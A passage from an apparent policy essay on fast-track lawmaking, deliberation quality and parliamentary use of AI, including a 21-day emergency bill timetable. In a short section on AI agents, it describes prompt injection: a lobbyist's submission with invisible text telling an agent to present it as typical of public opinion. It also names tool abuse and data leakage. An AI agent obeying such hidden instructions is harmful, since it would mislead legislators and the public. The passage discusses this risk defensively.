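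The index doesn't measure what is missing from a debate. Three hours of polite, well-argued speeches would score highly even if no care worker had heard of the bill. The index also doesn't measure whether anyone weighed the reasons or was open to them. LLMs make this weakness worse because they can easily write a speech with three reasons, an appeal to the common good and a respectful remark about the opposition.

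The other tool looks at the participants' opinions. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, developed the Deliberative Reason Index, which tests whether people's choices fit their reasons in a way that makes sense across the group. Each person rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, such as "Hospitals need to keep some faults confidential", and ranks a few options, such as publishing reports at once or after a delay. For every pair of people, the researchers calculate how closely the ratings agree (a) and how closely the rankings agree (b). Both are correlations, from −1 for opposite views to 1 for identical ones. Then:

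distance = |a − b| / √2

A pair's distance is zero if the two people agree about the options exactly as much as they agree about the considerations. The group's index rises as the distances across all pairs get smaller. Random answers give an index of about zero.

| Ana and Dina (invented) | Agreement on considerations (a) | Agreement on options (b) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.57 |
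| After discussion | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

At first Ana and Dina share most concerns but back opposing options, perhaps because campaign slogans have divided them into camps. After deliberating, they know they differ about hospitals, and their choices reflect this. They now agree less about the considerations, yet the index rises because it does not measure consensus. If the process were too short, many pairs would still have large distances.

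This index misses things too. The researchers write the list of statements beforehand, so if they leave out the risk to security, a group can score well without considering it. A group that shares a false belief can also be perfectly consistent. Among legislators, the rankings may mostly reflect party instructions. People also have to fill in the survey twice, and only 387 of the 722 participants did so in the forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. A parliament would do better to use both indexes and record who gave evidence and how many members changed their position.

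### How much time reflection takes

A citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, suggests that much of the thinking in deliberation happens before people discuss the issue together. The jurors, 12 residents, considered what to do with the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. They first received information, including testimony from witnesses, and then discussed the options. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer found that the jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the formal discussion. They describe much of what happened in that phase as "deliberation within", in which a person weighs reasons in their own head. Over the whole event, the jury's Deliberative Reason Index rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

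One jury of 12 is weak evidence. The information phase also came first, when views had the most room to change, and jurors could talk to one another during it. But if the finding holds, the quiet time around a debate may matter as much as the debate. Urgency in New Zealand keeps the debates and removes the waits, when the reverse might be better. AI can produce a clear briefing quickly and answer a juror's questions at any hour, but it can't weigh the information for her, for the same reasons that apply to agents who deliberate on a citizen's behalf.

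The OECD's good practice principles of 2020 recommend that citizens' assemblies meet in person for at least four full days, unless organisers can justify less, with time to learn and reflect between meetings. The OECD based these principles on nearly 300 past cases and advice from people who run such events. Four days is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb, but this evidence does not show that a group given two days would do measurably worse.

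Niemeyer and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of shortening deliberation. They compared 19 forums, expecting longer ones to produce better reasoning, but longer forums did no better than shorter ones. Scores on their index of reasoning rose in 16 of the forums, and taking part raised a person's score by 0.113 on average. The preparation of the group had the greatest effect. It ranged from very little to helping participants write their own rules for the discussion, and each step up a five-level scale was associated with an extra 0.076. This preparation mattered most on complex issues.

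These forums were not assigned their lengths at random, and organisers may have allowed more days for harder questions, which would hide a benefit of time. All the forums also lasted long enough to count as deliberative, so the result does not support cutting one to an afternoon. An experiment could give similar groups the same question and briefing but one, two or four days to deliberate, then compare their indexes and survey them again months later. Until someone runs one, the best guess is that, within the usual range, how organisers use the time matters more than how much of it they have. An organiser in a hurry would probably cut the first morning, when participants get to know each other and agree on rules, but this may be the worst part to lose.

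According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, participants at a workshop in Seoul heard that citizens' assemblies work because people reflect, listen and change their minds. On that view, AI helps more by improving this process than by simulating a larger crowd.

### What delay costs

Waiting favors those who prefer the present law, but the arguments for delay all rest on the assumption that it is neutral. While the accident bill waits, the present law stays in force, which is what companies that would rather not report accidents want. These companies can afford to keep lobbyists at work for 300 days, while a patients' group that depends on volunteers may give up after 60. Every extra stage also gives opponents another chance to block the bill, so a small group that could not win a vote may win by delaying the bill until time runs out.

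Ministers told the Lords committee much the same. Baker said that if a problem arises in spring or early summer, the government may have to legislate at once or wait almost a year for the next programme of bills. He asked what people would have said to him if another child had died in the meantime. JUSTICE, though critical of most fast-tracking, agreed that it would be irresponsible if Parliament could not act quickly in a crisis. Two of McLeay and colleagues' ten principles for good lawmaking favour speed: a government with a majority has a right to govern, and parliament should be able to legislate quickly in real emergencies.

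A slow legislature may also lose the chance to decide. The political theorist William Scheuerman argues in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) that the traditional separation of powers assumes legislatures can deliberate slowly and make general rules for the future, while executives deal with sudden events. As the economy and technology speed up, more problems look like sudden events, so power moves to the executive. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa adds that deliberation tends to take longer as societies become more diverse, because people share fewer assumptions. Politics then falls behind the things it is meant to govern and can only react to them.

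David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who spoke at the Seoul workshop, fears that competition will make this worse. He argues that as AI gets better at running institutions, governments will feel pressure to take people out of the process, because governments that answer to their citizens will fall behind those that put growth first. If he is right, a parliament that insists on its usual 300 days could lose its influence even if it preserves its procedure.

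Whether to wait therefore depends on the bill. Considering only the risk of a bad mistake, waiting is worthwhile if:

fall in the chance of a serious flaw × harm from the flaw > weekly cost of delay × weeks of delay

Suppose ten more weeks of deliberation would cut the chance of a serious flaw in the accident bill from 30% to 20%, and such a flaw would do €200 million of harm. Waiting would then prevent €20 million of harm on average. If the lack of a reporting duty costs €1 million a week, the delay costs €10 million and is worth it. If AI is spreading so fast that the weekly cost is €5 million, the delay costs €50 million and the legislature should act now.

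AI tools also change the calculation. If software finds half of the flaws on the first day, waiting ten weeks lowers the chance of harm from 15% to 10% and saves only €10 million, which equals the cost of waiting in the slower case. Better checking thus weakens one argument for delay, but it doesn't help the care workers who have not yet heard of the bill, and the formula doesn't count them. An irreversible flaw strengthens the case for waiting. If the harm were €2 billion instead of €200 million, the ten weeks would be worth waiting for even with the software and at a cost of €5 million a week.

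## Preparing to pass a law in weeks

When delay does more harm than good, a legislature has to act within weeks. It won't have time then to train staff, tidy its records or find out whether its software works, so it has to do these things beforehand, during ordinary business.

### What has to be ready

Senior officials from 23 parliaments compared their progress with AI at a meeting in Rome in May 2026. According to the IPU, the main barrier was a shortage of people with the skills and time for the work, followed by a shortage of money. Only a few parliaments have created posts for AI work. The others add it to existing jobs, where tasks without a named owner tend to be overlooked. A parliament preparing for an emergency should at least name who may approve a tool, who looks after each set of data and who can switch a tool off, with a deputy for each.

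The officials also discussed the unapproved AI tools that many staff and members use. Some members buy them with their allowances, outside any contract the parliament controls. During an emergency, a hospital's confidential accident report could easily end up in such a tool. The officials concluded that bans rarely work, because people use unapproved tools when the official ones don't meet their needs. One parliament built a library of tested connections to its systems, so staff can use their own tools within limits the parliament sets.

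Confidential material needs its own rules. Davies reports that the UK Parliament paused the full rollout of Microsoft's Copilot assistant because staff found, late in the trial, that the tool follows document-sharing links and might have exposed privileged papers. In Rome, officials considered labelling sensitive documents so that AI tools ignore them, which works only if staff label consistently. A parliament can test its safeguards by putting an invented secret in a restricted folder and asking the tool about it.

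Tools also need testing on unpleasant subjects. Copilot's safety filters block some political content, and they stopped one British MP from using it to write a newsletter. A filter like this might block a summary of evidence about a cyberattack or a poisoning just when a committee needs it.

One parliament at the Rome meeting had lost a model two weeks earlier, when the supplier switched it off. Staff had to find, test and approve a replacement, which could use up most of a three-week timetable. Keeping a second supplier's model ready and tested on the same material would avoid this delay. If each supplier has a 5% chance of failing during the three weeks, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. The failures are not independent if both models run in the same data centre. A second supplier is also useful if the first one's product caused the emergency, because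 a committee should not rely on a company's model to summarise the evidence against that company.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps without waiting for instructions, add further risks. The IPU lists three:

- Prompt injection: someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A lobbyist's submission might contain invisible text telling the agent to describe it as typical of public opinion.
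- Tool abuse: the agent uses a power that it has for another purpose, such as sending emails.
- Data leakage: the agent reveals something it read during the task.

The officials proposed that people control critical decisions, that oversight be independent of the agent, and that agents run in isolation, so that one mistake does not set off others. They also warned that adding agents to a badly designed process will probably make its weaknesses worse. For an emergency bill, it seems safest to let agents read and sort material but not send, delete or publish anything.

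### Whether to adopt AI early

In Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob argues that governments that adopt AI slowly are likely to adopt it badly later. Pressure to automate keeps rising, and a crisis may suddenly make it too strong to resist. Agencies would then buy systems in a hurry, with little testing and few staff who understand them. Those systems would be more capable and autonomous than today's, and a few powerful companies might control the supply. An agency that starts early can make its mistakes with less dangerous systems and on less important work.

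Vaintrob writes mainly about the US federal government, and she supports this step of the argument with reasoning rather than data on past crises. A small British case fits her argument. Members of the House of Commons used to table about 300 written questions a day, then began tabling up to 500. According to Davies, developers spent several months on AI tools to help staff cope. They made duplicate questions easier to find but made less progress on automatic editing, and staff eventually relieved the pressure by cutting the number of editing rules. An institution that waits until the work arrives to look for a tool may not get one in time, and sometimes simplifying the rules will help more.

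An obvious objection to adopting AI early is that a parliament could get stuck with weak tools. If it signs a five-year contract and stores its records in one supplier's format, it may still be using a poor model when much better ones exist. Vaintrob shares some of this concern and warns that enthusiasm can lead governments to invest in tools that don't help, that whoever controls a system may lock in its behaviour, and that routine use may make officials careless about risk.

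Much of the preparation will remain useful when the model changes, including clean legal texts, trained clerks and a set of test questions. A parliament can therefore invest heavily in these, keep its software contracts short and repeat the tests on every new model. Most parliaments already use AI in some form, so they have less choice about when to adopt it, and their urgent task is to test what their staff are already using.

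Vaintrob also recommends preparing for rushed adoption in case it happens anyway. Experts outside government could form standby teams that can join an agency at short notice, and agencies could keep backup systems and staff who can take over if automation fails. She advises a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, because officials will drop burdensome ones in a crisis. A parliament could decide in advance which checks on AI summaries staff must never skip. It would also need to vet the standby experts for ties to AI companies and let both the government and the opposition consult them.

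### Plans for faster change

If technology advanced 30 times as fast as it does today, even a bill passed in 21 days would lag behind by almost 21 months of progress at today's rate. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote Forethought's list of project ideas, therefore suggests settling some questions before growth accelerates.

One idea is for countries to agree that technology and the economy should grow no more than about five times as fast as in 2023. Another is to call a constitutional convention once AI reaches an agreed level of ability. In Finnveden's sketch, 1,000 people from around the world, with places allotted by population, would meet for a first round lasting a year. They would use approval voting, in which each person votes for every option they find acceptable.

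The convention seems to need the speed limit. If progress ran at 30 times today's pace, 30 years' worth would happen during the first round, and the delegates' early conclusions would be out of date before they finished. At five times today's pace, only five years' worth would happen. But a speed limit works only if rival countries can verify that all of them are obeying it, and Finnveden calls such verification a big open problem.

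A single legislature could act on some of Finnveden's other suggestions. The US Congress could pass a law promising other nations that the United States will not use powerful AI to violate their sovereignty. The promise would be hard to enforce, but he thinks it would make good behaviour somewhat more likely. He also wants a public list of questions that AI companies must answer, such as what their systems should do when the usual sources of authority disagree. A committee could send companies that list now and publish the replies. Finally, he proposes better ways to combine many people's preferences, so that leaders find it harder to dismiss what the public wants.

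Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, focuses more on the balance between the branches of government. He expects automation to benefit the executive most and argues that new laws alone could not restrain it. In the chapter *Rapid fire governance*, he proposes giving members of Congress AI as strong as the executive's best and as much total computing power as the executive has. Congress would also have automated inspectors, which both branches would vet. The inspectors would see everything the executive's AI agents read, wrote and reasoned. If they found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could quickly suspend payment for the executive's computing power.

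One part of this, direct access to incident records, would help with any emergency bill. After an AI accident, the ministry usually knows more than the committee, and a minister who controls the evidence can also control how urgent the problem looks. The records would let the committee check the minister's account. The power to suspend payments is riskier. If the same AI systems pay pensions and run air traffic control, cutting them off could harm the public more than the misconduct did, so Congress would probably hesitate to use that power. A Congress controlled by the president's party might not want to use it at all. Full access would also create a second place from which secrets could leak.

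Giving Congress more computing power doesn't guarantee that its members will be more independent either. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* points out that legislative offices could use AI mainly to turn the wishes of party leaders or interest groups into legal text, giving up their own power. Fisher presents his ideas as a starting point for debate and says that some of the ideas in the chapter are bad.

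### A 21-day timetable

Suppose doctors discover on a Sunday that a faulty update to an AI system has given patients in 60 hospitals the wrong drug doses. The supplier withdraws the update, but other hospits use similar systems. Current law doesn't require anyone to report such accidents, and the regulator can't suspend an update. The government proposes a bill that would only make reporting mandatory and let the regulator suspend updates, and that would expire after a year. Parliament has one chamber, and day 1 is a Monday.

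| Day | AI task | Human task and protected time | The public's way in | Stop or slow down if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find existing powers that might apply | Regulator and committee leaders judge whether those powers are enough (3 hours) | Parliament announces where to send evidence | Existing powers are enough, so no bill is necessary |
| 2 | Compare a stored draft with current law and pending bills | Minister and drafters settle each policy choice (6 hours) | Hospitals and patients send first accounts | The minister can't yet explain what went wrong |
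| 3 | Write plain summaries for each affected group | Chamber debates the case for speed and votes on the timetable (3 hours) | Parliament publishes the bill and summaries | Fewer than two-thirds vote for speed |
| 4–5 | Sort evidence and flag rare objections | Members read the bill (4 hours) | Anyone can write or phone | An objection shows a danger that a simple amendment can't fix |
| 6–7 | Continue sorting | No meetings in parliament | Unions, hospitals and patients' groups consult their members | An affected group has not received the text |
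| 8 | Transcribe and index the hearing | Committee questions the supplier, regulator and hospitals (6 hours) | Anyone can watch and suggest questions | Witnesses show that no other system is at risk |
| 9 | Compare answers with the written evidence | Committee questions patients, nurses, engineers and critics (6 hours) | People who sent evidence can ask to speak | The opposition's witnesses have not had a hearing |
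| 10–11 | Answer factual questions, with links to the evidence | Citizens' panel discusses the bill (12 hours) while parties negotiate | 50 residents sit on the panel | Most of the panel asks for more time |
| 12 | Match the panel's advice to clauses | Committee answers the panel (3 hours) | Parliament publishes the advice and answers | The committee has not answered |
| 13–14 | Group the amendments | No meetings; sponsors check the groups | Parliament publishes the amendments | There are too many to debate in 12 hours |
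| 15–16 | Update the text and check definitions | Committee debates and votes on every clause (12 hours) | Anyone can watch | Members have not debated a clause, so it drops out |
| 17–18 | Try the text on invented cases | Drafters and outside lawyers check the whole bill (8 hours) | Anyone can report an error | Someone finds a serious flaw |
| 19 | Check that the final text matches the published one | Chamber debates and votes (5 hours) | Parliament publishes each member's vote | The texts differ |
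| 20–21 | Draft guidance for hospitals | Regulator checks the guidance (4 hours); head of state signs | Hospitals send questions | The regulator isn't ready, so the start date moves |

Each committee member has 39 hours for reading, hearings and debate, during which party managers may not schedule anything else. By comparison, MPs had one day for the 2014 data retention law. The panel watches both hearings and then spends two days in its own discussion. Together these make up the four days the OECD recommends, but without the usual gaps for reflection.

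If a condition in the table's last column arises, the bill returns to normal speed unless the table lists a different result. The bill also returns to normal speed if a deadline is missed, or if an AI tool fails and there is no working substitute. Otherwise, officials would be tempted to skip the unfinished step to meet the deadline. A clerk should record whether a condition has arisen, and a committee chair from the opposition should decide disputed cases, because the minister will usually want to continue.

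The hypothetical bill in the earlier time budget took 300 days, and only 90 of those were for text work. Faster text work can therefore explain less than a third of the 279 days that this timetable saves. The rest come from people's decisions to give the bill an immediate slot, shorten the notice periods and leave out most of what the parties might bargain over.

People outside parliament have only 16 days from the publication of the bill to the last day for reporting errors, and a nurse working nights might well miss the whole process. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) treats six weeks as the minimum for a consultation, barring exceptional circumstances.

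Parliament should rehearse the timetable every year on an old bill whose faults are now known. Staff would learn which steps overrun, and whether the tools and hearings reveal the faults in time.

### Safeguards and how they fail

On day 3 the minister has to justify the hurry. The House of Lords Constitution Committee proposed in 2009 that ministers answer eight questions when they ask for a fast-track bill:

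1. Why is speed necessary?
2. What justifies it for each part of the bill?
3. How has the government made the most time for scrutiny?
4. How far could outside groups influence the policy?
5. Does the bill have a sunset clause, and if not, why not?
6. How will someone review the law afterwards, and if nobody will, why not?
7. Would existing law be enough?
8. Have the relevant committees had a chance to examine the bill?

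A minister can answer all eight with standard phrases, so the answers help only if members can reject them.

#### Narrow scope

The second question is meant to keep a bill narrow. A good test is whether leaving a clause out would cause serious harm before a normal bill could pass. In the dosing bill, the power to suspend an update passes this test, but a new licensing system for all medical AI does not.

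Narrow bills also leave more time for each amendment. In 12 hours, a committee can spend ten minutes on each of 72 amendments, but less than two and a half minutes on each of 300.

A law's wording can still widen its scope. On Saturday 12 April 2025, the British Parliament passed a law in one day to keep the blast furnaces in Scunthorpe running. One clause let a minister "do anything" to secure the continued and safe use of the steelworks. The minister in the Lords said the rest of the sentence limited this to what the company could do. One peer asked whether the minister would have to enter the steelworks in person and learned that officials could act instead. Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Debate* (2025) also records a complaint that the government had not properly answered a question about the use of force. Even a few hours of debate clarified the first two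 points, but peers had to leave the third for later.

#### Bills drafted in advance

Having a stored draft ready on day 2 saves drafting time. It also lets a committee examine the draft in an ordinary year, when nobody is angry and engineers have months to find its faults. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 drew on a draft that officials had prepared for a flu pandemic.

The next emergency will differ from the one the drafters imagined, though, and members may pass the prepared text even if it fits poorly. Ministries may also fill the drafts with measures they already want and wait for a crisis to make them easy to pass. Parliament should therefore publish the drafts, update them every year, and let a draft expire if no committee has examined it.

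#### Standing citizens' panels

Choosing 50 residents by lot takes weeks, so the panel has to exist before the accident. Its members can learn beforehand how bills work and agree on rules for their discussions. But over time they may become insiders whom lobbyists know by name. Replacing half of them every six months would reduce this risk, but each new group would need training.

A government could also choose to call the panel only when it expects support, so Day 10 should be part of the standard timetable, whatever the minister prefers. A committee with three hours to reply can barely respond to one assembly, let alone the millions of parallel assemblies that Fisher hopes AI will one day make possible.

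#### A minority right to delay

In the House of Lords, a rule prevents a bill from passing more than one stage in a day. To move faster, the government has to ask the House to suspend the rule, and any member can force a vote on that request. The vote gives a minority publicity but no power to delay the bill, because the majority can win it. Baroness Royall, then the government's leader in the Lords, told the Constitution Committee that the request "usually just goes through".

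The two-thirds vote on day 3 is stronger, since a government with a small majority would need some opposition support. But a party can then demand favours in return for its votes, and a government with a very large majority wouldn't need opposition votes. Parliament could also let a quarter of its members add three days, once per bill. They would sometimes use this to obstruct, but they could delay a bill by only three days. If people would die because of that delay, the regulator should have a short-term power to act in the meantime.

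#### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes the government return to parliament, where members can examine the law at normal speed. The clause fails when renewal becomes routine, as happened with Britain's 1974 terrorism law, which was meant to be temporary. How members renew the law therefore matters more than the expiry date. The Law Society proposed in 2009 that a single vote in Parliament should normally be enough to renew a law. The Hansard Society wanted renewal to require a new bill with ordinary scrutiny, which would be harder to treat as a formality. The dosing bill could require the government to publish a permanent replacement after six months, leaving parliament six more to consider it.

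Governments only sometimes use sunset clauses. The Coronavirus Act and the 2014 data retention law both had one. In the steel debate, the opposition peer Lord Hunt proposed an amendment to end the government's new powers after one year. The minister refused, arguing that the situation was unpredictable and that an arbitrary deadline would worry thousands of workers. She promised reports every four sitting weeks and a debate within six months, and Hunt withdrew his amendment. This promise is weaker than a sunset clause because the law continues even if the debate goes badly for the government.

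Her worry about the deadline was reasonable. In June 2026, 14 months later, MPs were still examining a bill to nationalise steel companies and repeal the emergency law, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. Hunt's amendment would have ended the powers in April, so ministers would have had to ask for more time. But they would then have had to explain why they still needed the powers, which is the purpose of a sunset clause. The Lords later tightened a sunset provision in the new bill so that ministers could extend it only in increments, as Westminster Brief records.

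The Constitution Committee has recommended since 2009 that fast-track laws normally include a sunset clause. In its 2025 standards, it went further and called fast-tracking inappropriate for changes meant to be permanent. The steel law shows that a government can ignore this advice. Nobody seems to have counted how many fast-track laws have sunset clauses or how often parliaments renew them, so a few British examples are the best evidence available.

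#### Review after enactment

The committee also wants a review of every fast-track law, ideally within a year and at most within two. At the time, the government usually planned to review laws after three years.

A review can be useful without taking much work. On 11 February 2009 the committee's chairman asked the chief prosecutor for England and Wales how often courts there had relied on the police-opinion rule in the anti-terrorism law that Parliament rushed through in 1998. The reply came nine days later and confirmed that, as far as anyone could tell, no prosecutor there had ever used the rule. The chief prosecutor for Northern Ireland explained part of the difficulty. A court might need to see the intelligence behind an officer's opinion before giving it much weight, and revealing that intelligence could endanger informants. Parliament might have learned this before the 1998 vote by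 spending an hour with an experienced prosecutor.

The reviewers will need records, and ministers have little reason to look for failure. The dosing bill should therefore require the regulator to count the reports it receives, the updates it suspends, and the suspensions that turn out to be unnecessary. It should also give the review to a committee that the government doesn't control. AI could help by searching court rulings and accident reports for signs that the law is failing.

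### Judging the process afterwards

A reviewer should judge the procedure separately from the law, because a process that bypasses parliament can still produce a good law. The table applies the definitions of acceleration and bypass to the main steps.

| Question | Record to check | Sign of acceleration | Sign of bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did every normal step take place before the vote that depended on it? | Official journal | The gaps were shorter | A step was missing or came too late to matter |
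| Did the usual people take it? | Attendance lists and minutes | Members heard evidence and voted on clauses | Officials or software settled the clauses, and members approved the result unread |
| Did they have time to think? | Protected hours, pages and amendments | Members used the hours for the bill | Other business filled the hours, or the text arrived during the debate |
| Could outsiders change the text? | Dates of evidence and amendments | Some changes followed from evidence, or members explained why not | The text was final before evidence arrived |
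| Could the minority slow the bill? | Votes on the timetable and requests for delay | The right was available, whether or not anyone used it | The majority suspended the right |
| What happened when a stop condition arose? | Clerk's log | The bill slowed down or ended | The process continued without a recorded reason |
| Did the emergency powers end on time? | Later laws and votes | They expired, or a normal bill replaced them | Members renewed them without new evidence |

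The reviewer should judge each step separately, because a parliament may accelerate its drafting and hearings but bypass public consultation, and a single overall score would hide this. The reviewer should answer the first six questions within a month of the vote, before people forget and staff delete drafts, and the seventh when the sunset date arrives.
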